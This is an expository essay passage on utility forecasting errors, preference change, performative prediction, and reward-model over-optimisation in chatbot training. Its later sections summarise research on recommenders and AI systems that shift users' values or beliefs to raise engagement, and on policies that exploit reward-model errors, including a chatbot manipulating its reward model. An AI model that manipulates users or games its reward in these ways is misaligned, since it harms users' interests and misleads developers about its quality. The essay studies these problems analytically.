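In a 2006 article on experienced utility, Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler described four situations in which people tend to mispredict what they will enjoy. People may be in a different state when they choose than when they experience the outcome, the choice may draw their attention to things they won't notice later, they may misjudge their past experiences, or they may not foresee how far they will adapt.

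Hunger is a good example of a changing state. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Among those who were to get it just after lunch, 42% of the workers who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who had recently eaten. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin later called this error projection bias and described it with a formula:

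predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

where α is 0 for someone who predicts perfectly and 1 for someone who assumes she will always feel as she does now. Suppose a bag of crisps is worth 5 to a woman when she is hungry and 1 after lunch. If α is 0.5, she predicts while hungry that it will be worth 3 after lunch, and will pay up to three times what it turns out to be worth to her. A shop whose customers usually order when they are hungry could predict these orders very well and still overestimate how much people enjoy the food.

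Comparing options can mislead people even if their own state doesn't change. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. The other groups considered only one figure each. The table gives the average answers for three of the figures:

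| Copies sold | Considered with the other figures | Considered alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all the figures expected a large difference between selling 80 copies and selling 240. Students who saw only one figure were about equally happy with any of the three. The sales were hypothetical, so this study shows how comparison changes people's judgements but only suggests how they would feel. But people usually choose between several options and then live with one. Hsee and Zhang expect someone with two job offers to overestimate how much happier she would be with a salary of $70,000 than with $60,000, because she won't have the other salary to compare it with once she starts work. She is less likely to overestimate the difference between an interesting job and a tedious one, because she will notice every day whether her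 work is interesting, even with no other job to compare it with. She may therefore take the tedious job for the extra money. The comparisons that developers use to train reward models could exaggerate small differences in the same way, since raters see two answers side by side and users normally see one.

Misjudged memories caused the mistake in the cold-water study, and further experience may not correct it. In a similar experiment, participants heard an unpleasant noise for ten seconds at 78 decibels, and the same noise followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. When asked which they would rather hear again, they tended to choose the longer noise, and this tendency did not change over ten decisions. This is a problem for McFadden's argument that practice makes people's choices reliable. A commuter can learn from arriving late because the clock shows the mistake, but someone who judges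 a noise by its ending has the same favourable memory after each repetition. Schwarz and Xu (2011) write in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?* that the consistency of expectation, choice and memory "clouds the lessons of experience".

People also underestimate how far they will get used to things. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors to predict how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused tenure, and compared the predictions with reports from former assistant professors who had been through it. The forecasters expected a large difference in the first five years, but those who had been refused tenure in that period were about as happy as those who had got it. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people judge a lasting condition by the event that begins it. For example, most people imagine life with paraplegia by imagining the accident.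 Smaller changes can be hard to predict too. In experiments by Kahneman and Jackie Snell, participants couldn't predict how their liking for ice cream, yoghurt or a piece of music would change over a week of eating or hearing it repeatedly.

### A dispute about the questions

In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that some of these errors come from the way researchers ask about feelings. If a researcher asks a voter how she will feel if her candidate loses, she thinks about the election. If the researcher asks a few weeks later how she feels in general, she may think about her job and her children. Her second answer will probably be milder even if she predicted her feelings about the election perfectly. When Levine and colleagues made it clear that they were asking about feelings toward the event itself, the overestimation shrank or disappeared.

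Gilbert and Timothy Wilson replied that many forecasting studies don't have this flaw, and that people overestimate the impact of events just as much in them. Levine and colleagues took a position between the two in a later review, *Predicted and Remembered Emotion* (2017). They concluded that people predict the intensity of an emotion more accurately than their general emotional state, and that they can underestimate their feelings as well as overestimate them, depending on how their attention and their view of the event change.

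This distinction makes a large difference to total utility. Suppose the voter correctly predicts that she will be 5 points less happy whenever she thinks about the result, but she thinks about it for only a tenth of the day. Her average happiness falls by half a point. If she had expected to think about it all day, she overestimated the effect on her average happiness by a factor of ten. So Levine's criticism shows that people know more about their emotions than some studies suggested, but it doesn't show that they can accurately forecast how happy they will be over a whole day.

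*Thinking About Values in Prospect and Retrospect* (Huber, Lynch and colleagues, 1997) describes a couple choosing between balcony seats and better ones at the theatre. On the night, their happiness may depend far more on their jobs and family than on the view. But if someone asks whether they are glad they paid extra to see the actors clearly, they will probably say yes. A platform that surveys customers about a feature they paid for could therefore get a favourable answer about something they hardly noticed.

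### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems. He uses "wanting" to mean a pull towards a reward, which is often triggered by the sight or smell of something associated with it and can differ from what a person consciously plans to do. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting the reward. The two normally occur together, but if one can occur without the other, people could be strongly drawn to things they don't enjoy.

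Much of the evidence comes from rats. Like human babies, rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, so researchers can measure how much a rat likes a taste without looking at how hard it works to get the food. Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the brain areas most involved in reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips as much as before when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. Mice with unusually high levels of dopamine ran towards a sweet reward more eagerly than other mice but didn't seem to like its taste more than the others did.

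In another experiment, published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a metal lever would appear just before a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although every taste of the salt they could remember had been disgusting. So wanting isn't always based on remembered pleasure. In this case the rats wanted something they would have liked, because rats short of salt do like the taste. A model fitted to their past behaviour would have predicted that they would stay away.

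Wanting is harder to separate from enjoyment in people, because lip-licking is not a reliable sign that they are enjoying something. Some patients with Parkinson's disease start to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, and stop when they come off them, as one would expect if the drugs increased wanting. These patients may still enjoy gambling. But if Berridge is right, decision utility can rise without any rise in experienced utility, and even without a mistaken forecast. A gambler could go to the casino knowing that he won't enjoy the evening, and a preference model could predict every visit while measuring only how strongly he wants to go.

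### What else people choose for

How often people choose what they expect to make them happier is a separate question from whether their expectations are correct. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 and allowing 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 and allowing six hours. Respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life.

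The two answers matched 83% of the time on average, but the figure ranged from well below 50% to above 95% depending on the scenario, the group and the wording. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. Questions about satisfaction with life predicted choices better than questions about feeling happy.

When respondents chose the option they expected to make them less happy, they tended to expect other benefits from it, most importantly a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. They also chose the option with more money more often than they expected it to make them happier. Choice and expected happiness matched least often in scenarios that resembled what students considered the important decisions in their lives.

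Poor forecasting can't explain these mismatches, because each respondent was comparing a choice with her own forecast. Careless answers could explain some of them, but Benjamin and colleagues estimated this kind of error by giving some respondents the same survey twice, and their main results held up. People seem to care about things other than their own happiness, at least when they answer surveys. Someone who takes a demanding job to pay for her sister's treatment may be right that it will make her less happy, and taking it isn't a mistake.

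The 83% figure also doesn't measure how often people choose what will make them happier. Suppose that forecasts are right 80% of the time, and equally often whether or not people follow them. People would then end up with the happier option in about 70% of cases, since 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2 is 0.698. The true figure is unknown, because nobody followed these respondents to see how their lives turned out. Mitrouchev goes further and argues that it is still hard to claim significant evidence of a gap between experienced utility and decision utility. That seems too strong for the cold-water study, where participants reported their pain as they felt it and then chose more of it. It is more reasonable for jobs, marriages and other large choices, where researchers can hardly ever compare what a person chose with what she turned down.

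### Whether experience is the right standard

Kahneman eventually concluded that most people weren't interested in the moment-by-moment happiness he had tried to measure, though he still thought it was important. In a 2018 interview with the newspaper Haaretz, which Mitrouchev quotes, he said that people "want to be satisfied with their life" and care about the story they tell about it.

Even if he was right, his finding doesn't settle what is good for people. After rejecting choice as a standard because it doesn't lead to the best experiences, it would be strange to reject experience only because people don't choose it. A better reason to give weight to satisfaction is that people still endorse it when they think carefully. A nurse who has worked night shifts for thirty years may judge that she has lived well, even though she already knows that she was tired for most of them and would have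 given low ratings at the time.

Satisfaction also has a weakness, because people judge their lives from memory. If a man remembers a long illness by its last good week, his satisfaction may reflect the same neglect of duration that led students to prefer the longer trial. People agree that duration matters when researchers draw their attention to it, so a judgement that ignores it may not be a considered one.

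People value remembered experience partly because they enjoy the memories themselves. An article by the Association for Psychological Science quotes researchers who suggest that people go on holiday partly because they will enjoy looking forward to it and looking back on it for longer than the trip lasts. Huber and colleagues make a similar point about weddings and graduations. The theory of total utility can include the pleasure of remembering, because it is also an experience and counts when it happens. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin treat a safari and the slide shows afterwards as one long outcome. A wet and miserable hike could therefore be worth taking if the hikers laughed about it for years. However, *Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017) reports that people overestimate how much they will look back on events, because they consider how much they would like to do so but not how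 soon other things will take their attention.

None of this makes the longer cold-water trial a good choice, since it involves more pain overall. But it raises a difficult question about consent. A doctor could add a few minutes of milder pain to the end of a procedure solely to give the patient a better memory of it. Most patients would presumably refuse if the doctor described the plan, yet patients who had been through both versions would probably choose the longer one next time. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that there is a simple answer to which preference should count.

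The patient's answer based on the description seems the better guide to how much pain she will feel, because she takes the extra minutes into account. But she has never felt the difference between the two endings and may underestimate how much she would mind the abrupt one. Explaining the facts to people who have felt both doesn't necessarily make the two preferences agree. According to Wirtz and colleagues, even after researchers explained the difference, participants in the cold-water research still preferred the trial they remembered as less painful.

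Kahneman and colleagues don't think such results justify overruling people. They reject only the argument that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them, and suggest that the value of freedom and the danger of abused power are better reasons to leave them alone. A modeller can accept those reasons and still need to know which outcomes are better, for example when someone asks for advice or a default has to be set.

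One proposal is to use choices and reported feelings together. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes a woman, Norma, who must divide some money between herself and another person. She splits it equally because she would feel responsible for an unfair result, though she would be happier if somebody else decided to give her everything. A planner who relied on her choices would wrongly conclude that an equal split was the best one to choose for her. The paper therefore suggests using surveys to describe the states of mind that different outcomes produce, and choices to find out which of those states people prefer. This would let people give weight to purpose or pride as well as pleasure. But researchers would still have to decide which states of mind to ask about, and a survey that left out the feeling of responsibility would miss why Norma shares the money.

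## Preferences that change, and predictions that change them

A patient presumably cares about much the same things after a colonoscopy as before it, so her later judgement can show that her earlier one was mistaken. But a new career or a first child can change what a person cares about, so her later choices show what she values by then, which may differ from what she valued when she decided.

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Aneri, who can either train as a police officer or work in conservation. Conservation offers more self-direction and suits her present values better. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation would suit her now.

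Suppose a preference model fitted to Aneri's past choices favours conservation, but she joins the police. Five years later, the model predicts her recent choices badly because conformity now matters much more to her. It may still have been exactly right about her preferences when she applied. A model that had overestimated how much she valued conformity at that time would pass the same test.

### Valuing what one has never experienced

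The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that standard decision theory can't handle some of life's biggest choices. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and also changes their core preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of tasting durian for the first time, which teaches people what the fruit is like but doesn't otherwise change them. Becoming a parent usually changes their preferences as well.

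The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out an argument about choosing whether to have a child. A rational chooser needs a value for each possible outcome. The value of having a child depends largely on what it will be like for her, which she can't know beforehand, so she can't assign that value. Even if she could, it would reflect her present preferences, which may change once she is a parent.

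Some philosophers reply that a prospective parent can know a good deal in advance. Elizabeth Harman points to people who have cared for a much younger sibling. Paul answers that such people may already have been through the transformation. Another reply uses the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but can't describe it, so it seems rational to look. Paul objects that someone who relies on other people's ratings isn't choosing authentically, because she isn't going by her own view of what her life would be like.

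The mystery box seems a good answer to the problem of ignorance, but it doesn't help with changing preferences. A preference model does something similar when it uses other people's data to estimate what an option is worth to someone who has never tried it. If 95% of parents are glad they had children, a model that predicts gladness for every new parent will be right 95% of the time. But those parents are judging by preferences that parenthood helped to form, and people who stayed childless may be just as glad. Paul (2019) gives the example of an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. A friend who has already accepted may recommend it warmly, but is now judging by a vampire's preferences.

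### Weighing past, present and future values

Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide as if on behalf of a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The value of an option is a weighted average:

value of an option = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the values her selves at different times would give the outcome of taking that option, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1.

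Suppose Aneri gives conservation a value of 6 now and would still give it 6 later. She gives police work 3 now but would give it 6.5 once she was used to it. If she weighs her present and future selves equally, conservation averages 6 and police work 4.75. Police work scores higher only if her future self gets more than about 86% of the weight. A test that measured only her later satisfaction would favour police work, by 6.5 to 6.

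Pettigrew argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is a bad reason for a choice. It ignores what the person values now. It can also favor the worse option, because a person can be glad she chose something over the alternative and still hate it. In one of his examples, a cafeteria offers two menus. The first begins with a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with sorbet. The second begins with a pill that makes her hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and ends with chocolate. She will prefer chocolate whichever menu she picks, so she would regret the first and be glad she chose the second. But the first is clearly better, because she ends up with a dessert she loves.

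Suppose sorbet and chocolate are worth 8 and 9 to a person after she takes one pill, and −9 and −8 after she takes another. Chocolate is worth 1 more than sorbet in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that she will choose chocolate 73% of the time after either pill. A preference model fitted to her dessert choices therefore could not show which pill makes the desserts worth more to her.

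This is also a difficulty for Pettigrew, who needs to compare how much different selves value things. Paul doubts that anyone can do so reliably, and she objects that his method treats a woman's future self like a third party. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) raises a more practical objection. Fernando wants to sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, and argues that people may reasonably give more weight to selves who share more of their present memories and values. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning she should commit the money to portraits, though her later values seem morally better.

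Burri concludes that the theory gives limited guidance, because rationality alone requires only that the weights add up to 1. This seems right, and more data would not help, because even a model that predicted the choices of both Fernandas perfectly would not show how much weight each should get.

### Predictions that change their own test

A preference model can change the person whose choices it predicts, just as Aneri's job changes her. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make it less likely to come true. In a later survey, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out that if a traffic service predicts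 a clear road, drivers will switch to it and fill it up.

Modellers normally measure a model's average error on data that they assume the model didn't affect. Perdomo and colleagues measure it on the data that result from using the model, and call this the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model, ℓ is its error on an observation Z, and D(θ) is the distribution of observations once people act on the model's predictions. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on those observations produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

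They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics fits a film service. Suppose a viewer would watch 70% of the thrillers the service suggests and 30% of the documentaries if its predictions had no influence. But the service displays a title more prominently when it predicts that she is likely to watch it. Every 10 percentage points by which its prediction exceeds 50% raise her chance of watching by 2 points, and every 10 points below 50% lower it by 2.

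The service first predicts that thrillers will make up 70% of her viewing, and they make up 74%. It retrains and predicts 74%, and the actual share is 74.8%. The two figures settle at 75%, where the prediction is exactly right and the model is stable. The new data would not show that the share was 70% without the service's influence.

A model that predicted 83% for thrillers and 17% for documentaries would be wrong, because the actual figures would be about 77% and 23%. Yet it would do better than the stable model on both average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188) and predictive accuracy (77% compared with 75%), because exaggerated predictions make her behaviour more predictable.

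Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can predict well, which are learning the patterns in people's present behaviour and steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it. Stability also doesn't guarantee low error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which repeated retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

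### A year of thrillers

In that example, the service affected only what the viewer watched. If her tastes change too, its predictions can become more accurate while it gets worse at satisfying the tastes she had when she signed up.

Suppose documentaries and comedies are each worth 2 to a woman and thrillers are worth 1. Offered one of each, she picks a documentary 42% of the time, a comedy 42% and a thriller 16%. A model that uses only these values can correctly predict at most 42% of her choices. Her choices are worth 1.84 on average.

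Her streaming service now shows her nothing except thrillers for a year. She gets a taste for them and loses the habit of watching anything else, so that thrillers are worth 4 to her and the other two 1 each. When the service offers her all three again, she picks a thriller 91% of the time:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy | 42% | 91% |
| Lowest possible log loss | 1.02 | 0.37 |
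| Average value of her choices, by her starting values | 1.84 | 1.09 |

Both measures of prediction improve greatly, but her choices are worth much less by her starting values. By her new values they are worth 3.73 on average, a large apparent gain. However, only differences between values affect the predictions, so the new values could equally be 1, −2 and −2, with an average of 0.73. As with the two pills, her choices don't show whether she enjoys her evenings more than she used to.

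*SimUSER* (2025) tried something similar with 50 simulated users, each played by a language model. The recommender showed them only action and horror films. They came to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and tended to rate very different genres lower. This is weak evidence about people, since a language model may just continue the pattern in its prompt.

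### Recommenders that plan ahead

The streaming service in the example had no incentive to narrow the woman's taste, but a recommender that maximises long-run engagement may have one, because some tastes are easier to satisfy or predict than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated users whose true preferences were observable.

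Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and all the users started near 130°. They chose items by the logit formula, with less noise if their taste was near certain points on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from users with those tastes. The users also gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommendations to satisfy.

One recommender maximised immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, to maximise engagement over the whole period. A third also planned ahead, but the researchers rewarded it for choices that would have suited users' starting preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged in three ways:

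| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with added rewards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender did best by the usual measure, which judges each choice by the user's preferences at that moment. It moved most users to one region of the circle, where the items they chose had slightly negative value by their starting preferences. The recommender that looked only one step ahead moved them in the same direction, but less far.

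The third recommender was rewarded for the scores in the last two columns, so its high scores there are unsurprising. It lost about 30% of engagement, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, but a company would surely notice a loss of that size.

A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also used records of what users saw and chose to fit a model of how tastes change. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated the long-run recommender's total, measured by users' starting preferences, at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. A designer relying on it would have seen a modest benefit where there was none. The researchers also acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that recommenders would gain by changing users' tastes, which may not be true of every real platform.

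### Eight ways to allow for changing values

Two years later, a group with some of the same members asked what an AI system should maximise if people's values can change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extended the standard model of an agent that takes actions and collects rewards. In their version, the reward for an action depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change that state.

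In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man who initially doesn't want them. The first exposure is worth −100 to him but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure is then worth 100. A system that maximizes his total reward, with each reward judged by his values at the time, will convert him if it has at least three steps. They prove more generally that when influence is irreversible and a person has only two possible sets of values, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change the person's values if the new ones allow a higher long-run average reward.

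Judging everything by his starting values would protect this man, but it fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and he would hate the life if he had it. A system that served his starting values would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each:

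| Objective | What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's value by the person's values at that moment | It pays to give her values that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Total value by her values at the end | Her earlier objections don't count, so influence pays even more |
| Initial reward | Total value by her values at the start | It can stop her changing her mind, or push her into a life she will hate |
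| Natural shifts reward | Value by the values she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her values improve further, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, as long as her values develop as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The value of the next step only | It permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
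| Privileged reward | Value by one set of values that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and the system may still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Improvements on doing nothing that no set of values she could come to have would reject | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

The last objective permits influence in some cases. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as leaving the system switched off under every set of values the person could come to have. Among such policies, the system picks one that it can't improve under some values without making it worse under others. A tutor's lessons could be unambiguously desirable if the student would approve of them both as a beginner and as the expert she becomes. But failing under a single possible set of values rules a policy out, so in the conspiracy example the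 system may do nothing at all.

They also point out that a different story with the same mathematics can change how we judge the influence. In a version about opera instead of conspiracy theories, a woman dislikes her first performance but comes to love opera, and many people would say that the system had helped her. The numbers are identical in both stories, so no one could calculate from them which change was good for the person.

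### Experiments on real users

Experiments show that recommendations can change what real people think and do. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative, but didn't affect which party they identified with. The University of St.Gallen suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift.

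Switching the ranked feed off did not have the opposite effect. Users kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow. This may help explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effects from turning ranking off. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that those studies couldn't determine whether the algorithm had already shaped users' views. Later data also becomes harder to interpret, because a modeller who saw only the list of accounts a user follows would naturally read it as the user's own choice, although an earlier version of the feed helped produce it.

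Another experiment concerns tastes in content rather than political opinions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised trial of a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from how users behaved during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds. Users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The paper suggests that platforms could use such campaigns to discover preferences they had missed. But the campaign might also have created some of those preferences, and higher engagement is consistent with both explanations.

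Repeated use of a chatbot may affect people more than a single conversation does. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. In a month-long study, this affected whether people said goodbye to the chatbot, which the researchers treat as a sign of attachment. It did not in a study with a single exposure. The researchers worry that repeated exposure could make people want more AI companionship and so create "self-reinforcing cycles of demand". However, comparing the two studies doesn't establish that repeated exposure caused the difference, and the cycle is still a conjecture.

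### Learning and manipulation

People often welcome changes in their tastes, and sometimes seek them out. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. He knows that spending time with his friend Gail would change him in that way. A preference model based only on his present tastes would keep recommending serious films, which wouldn't help him make the change he wants. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence can be the main benefit of an AI system, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

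This is a good reply to anyone who wants recommenders to leave people's tastes alone, which is probably impossible. But it doesn't justify every change, so we still need to distinguish learning from manipulation. A person's approval afterwards isn't enough, because someone who has become a conspiracy theorist also approves of the change. Requiring approval beforehand would be too strict, since people are often grateful for discoveries they would have refused. Giang's case suggests looking at what a person wants her own values to be. Carroll and colleagues say that their framework can't express such wishes directly, and suggest extending it so that people can rate changes from one set of values to another. But many people have no view about a change until it has happened.

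How the change comes about seems at least as important. A film course might give the woman in the example a taste for thrillers by showing her what is clever about them, while her documentaries remain available. The streaming service gave her the same taste by hiding everything else. One difference is whether she would keep the taste if she learned how she had acquired it and had the alternatives back. Another is whether the influence would stop if it were harming her. A good teacher would stop, but a recommender trained on engagement would continue as long as she kept watching. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms with enough power over what people see can steer them towards whatever is most profitable.

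A platform could partly check the first difference by restoring the documentaries for a few months and telling her why they had disappeared. If she went back to them, her taste for thrillers had probably depended on the restriction. If she didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because habits can outlast their causes, as they did for the users of X who kept following the activists.

Platforms can also give random recommendations to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compare their choices with everyone else's. This would show how much the recommender had changed people's behaviour, which a test on ordinary held-out data can't show. The comparison wouldn't show which group had better tastes, and random recommendations influence people too.

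## When a preference model becomes a training target

A recommender can change the viewer whose choices it predicts. Training a chatbot on a reward model's scores may leave the users unchanged, but it changes the chatbot's answers. The reward model learned to score ordinary answers, but it is then used to score answers that training has selected for their high scores. A test set collected before this training contains few such answers.

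Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a question, worth 10, 4 and 0 to the user. One reward model ranks the best answer first but swaps the other two. A second model swaps the top two and ranks the worthless answer last. Each model ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 66.7%. But a chatbot that learns to give the highest-scoring answer will give the answer worth 10 under the first model, for a regret of 0, and the answer worth 4 under the second, for a regret of 6.

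Accuracy counts every pair of answers equally, but the result of training depends on which answer ranks first. This difference can matter a lot when there are many answers. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 answers correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. It is wrong about only the 99 pairs that include that answer, out of 4,950, so it is 98% accurate. Training the chatbot with it would still lead the chatbot to the worst answer.

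Ordinary use might not reveal the problem for a long time. In best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to use a reward model, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the chatbot writes the overrated answer 1% of the time, users see it 1% of the time when n is 1, 10% when n is 10, and 63% when n is 100.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. The usual wording of Goodhart's law came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They use "over-optimisation" to mean training so hard on a reward model's scores that the true quality of the answers suffers.

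Measuring true quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human labels, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising.

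The researchers measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score from best-of-n sampling is

gain = d(α − βd)

where α is how fast quality improves at first and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance it is back to zero, and beyond that the answers are worse than they were before any optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

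Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. Proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, whether they had reached that loss through size or through more data. This finding favours testing on held-out data, though Gao and colleagues call the evidence for it weak.

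To explain the fall in quality, they use four versions of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished:

- **Regressional.** The score is the true value plus random noise, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest noise. If values and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better.
- **Extremal.** A pattern that holds for ordinary answers breaks down for unusual ones. Longer answers may be better up to a page, and a reward model may go on rewarding length at ten pages.
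- **Causal.** Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.
- **Adversarial.** The chatbot actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable enough for this, and warned against extrapolating their formulas to systems that are.

Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall by itself, because a higher score would still mean a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal version of Goodhart's law. Their experiment treated the gold model's labels as correct by definition, so it doesn't capture the errors human labellers can make by choosing an answer that only looks good.

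Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, later found the same effect in a wide range of simulated environments. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation occurs with this method too and follows the same formula.

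Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. With 300,000 comparisons, log M is about 12.6, so allowing a divergence much beyond 13 brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Data also has sharply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. In experiments with a gold model, this formula fitted the best achievable score far better than one in which gains grow in proportion to the data. But Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find the best stopping point for each proxy, which a real developer can't do, and they haven't yet tested the formula on human preferences.

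### Low error and high regret

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a reward model can have a low average error on its training distribution and still lead to a policy with high regret, as the model that misplaced one answer in 100 illustrates.

In the theorem, error is the average gap between learned and true rewards, relative to the range of the true rewards. Suppose everything a bad policy does makes up less than 1% of the training distribution. Then some reward model has an average error below 1% and still makes that policy optimal. One such model gives the highest reward to the bad policy's actions and the correct reward to everything else. The same holds for any other error level. The condition is easy to meet for a chatbot, because it has an enormous number of possible answers and nearly all of them are very rare in any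 dataset.

Fluri and colleagues also proved that a low enough error guarantees low regret if the training distribution gives some probability to every possible action. But how low the error must be depends on how rare the rarest actions are. If a terrible answer makes up 0.01% of the training data, a reward model can overrate it by the whole range of rewards and raise its average error by only 0.01% of that range. They found that similar problems remain when developers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point.

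These theorems show that bad reward models with low error exist, but they don't show that ordinary training often produces them. The falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues reported are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. The theorem explains why a larger test set of the same kind may not help, since the terrible answer would be just as rare in it.

### Measuring the distance to the true values

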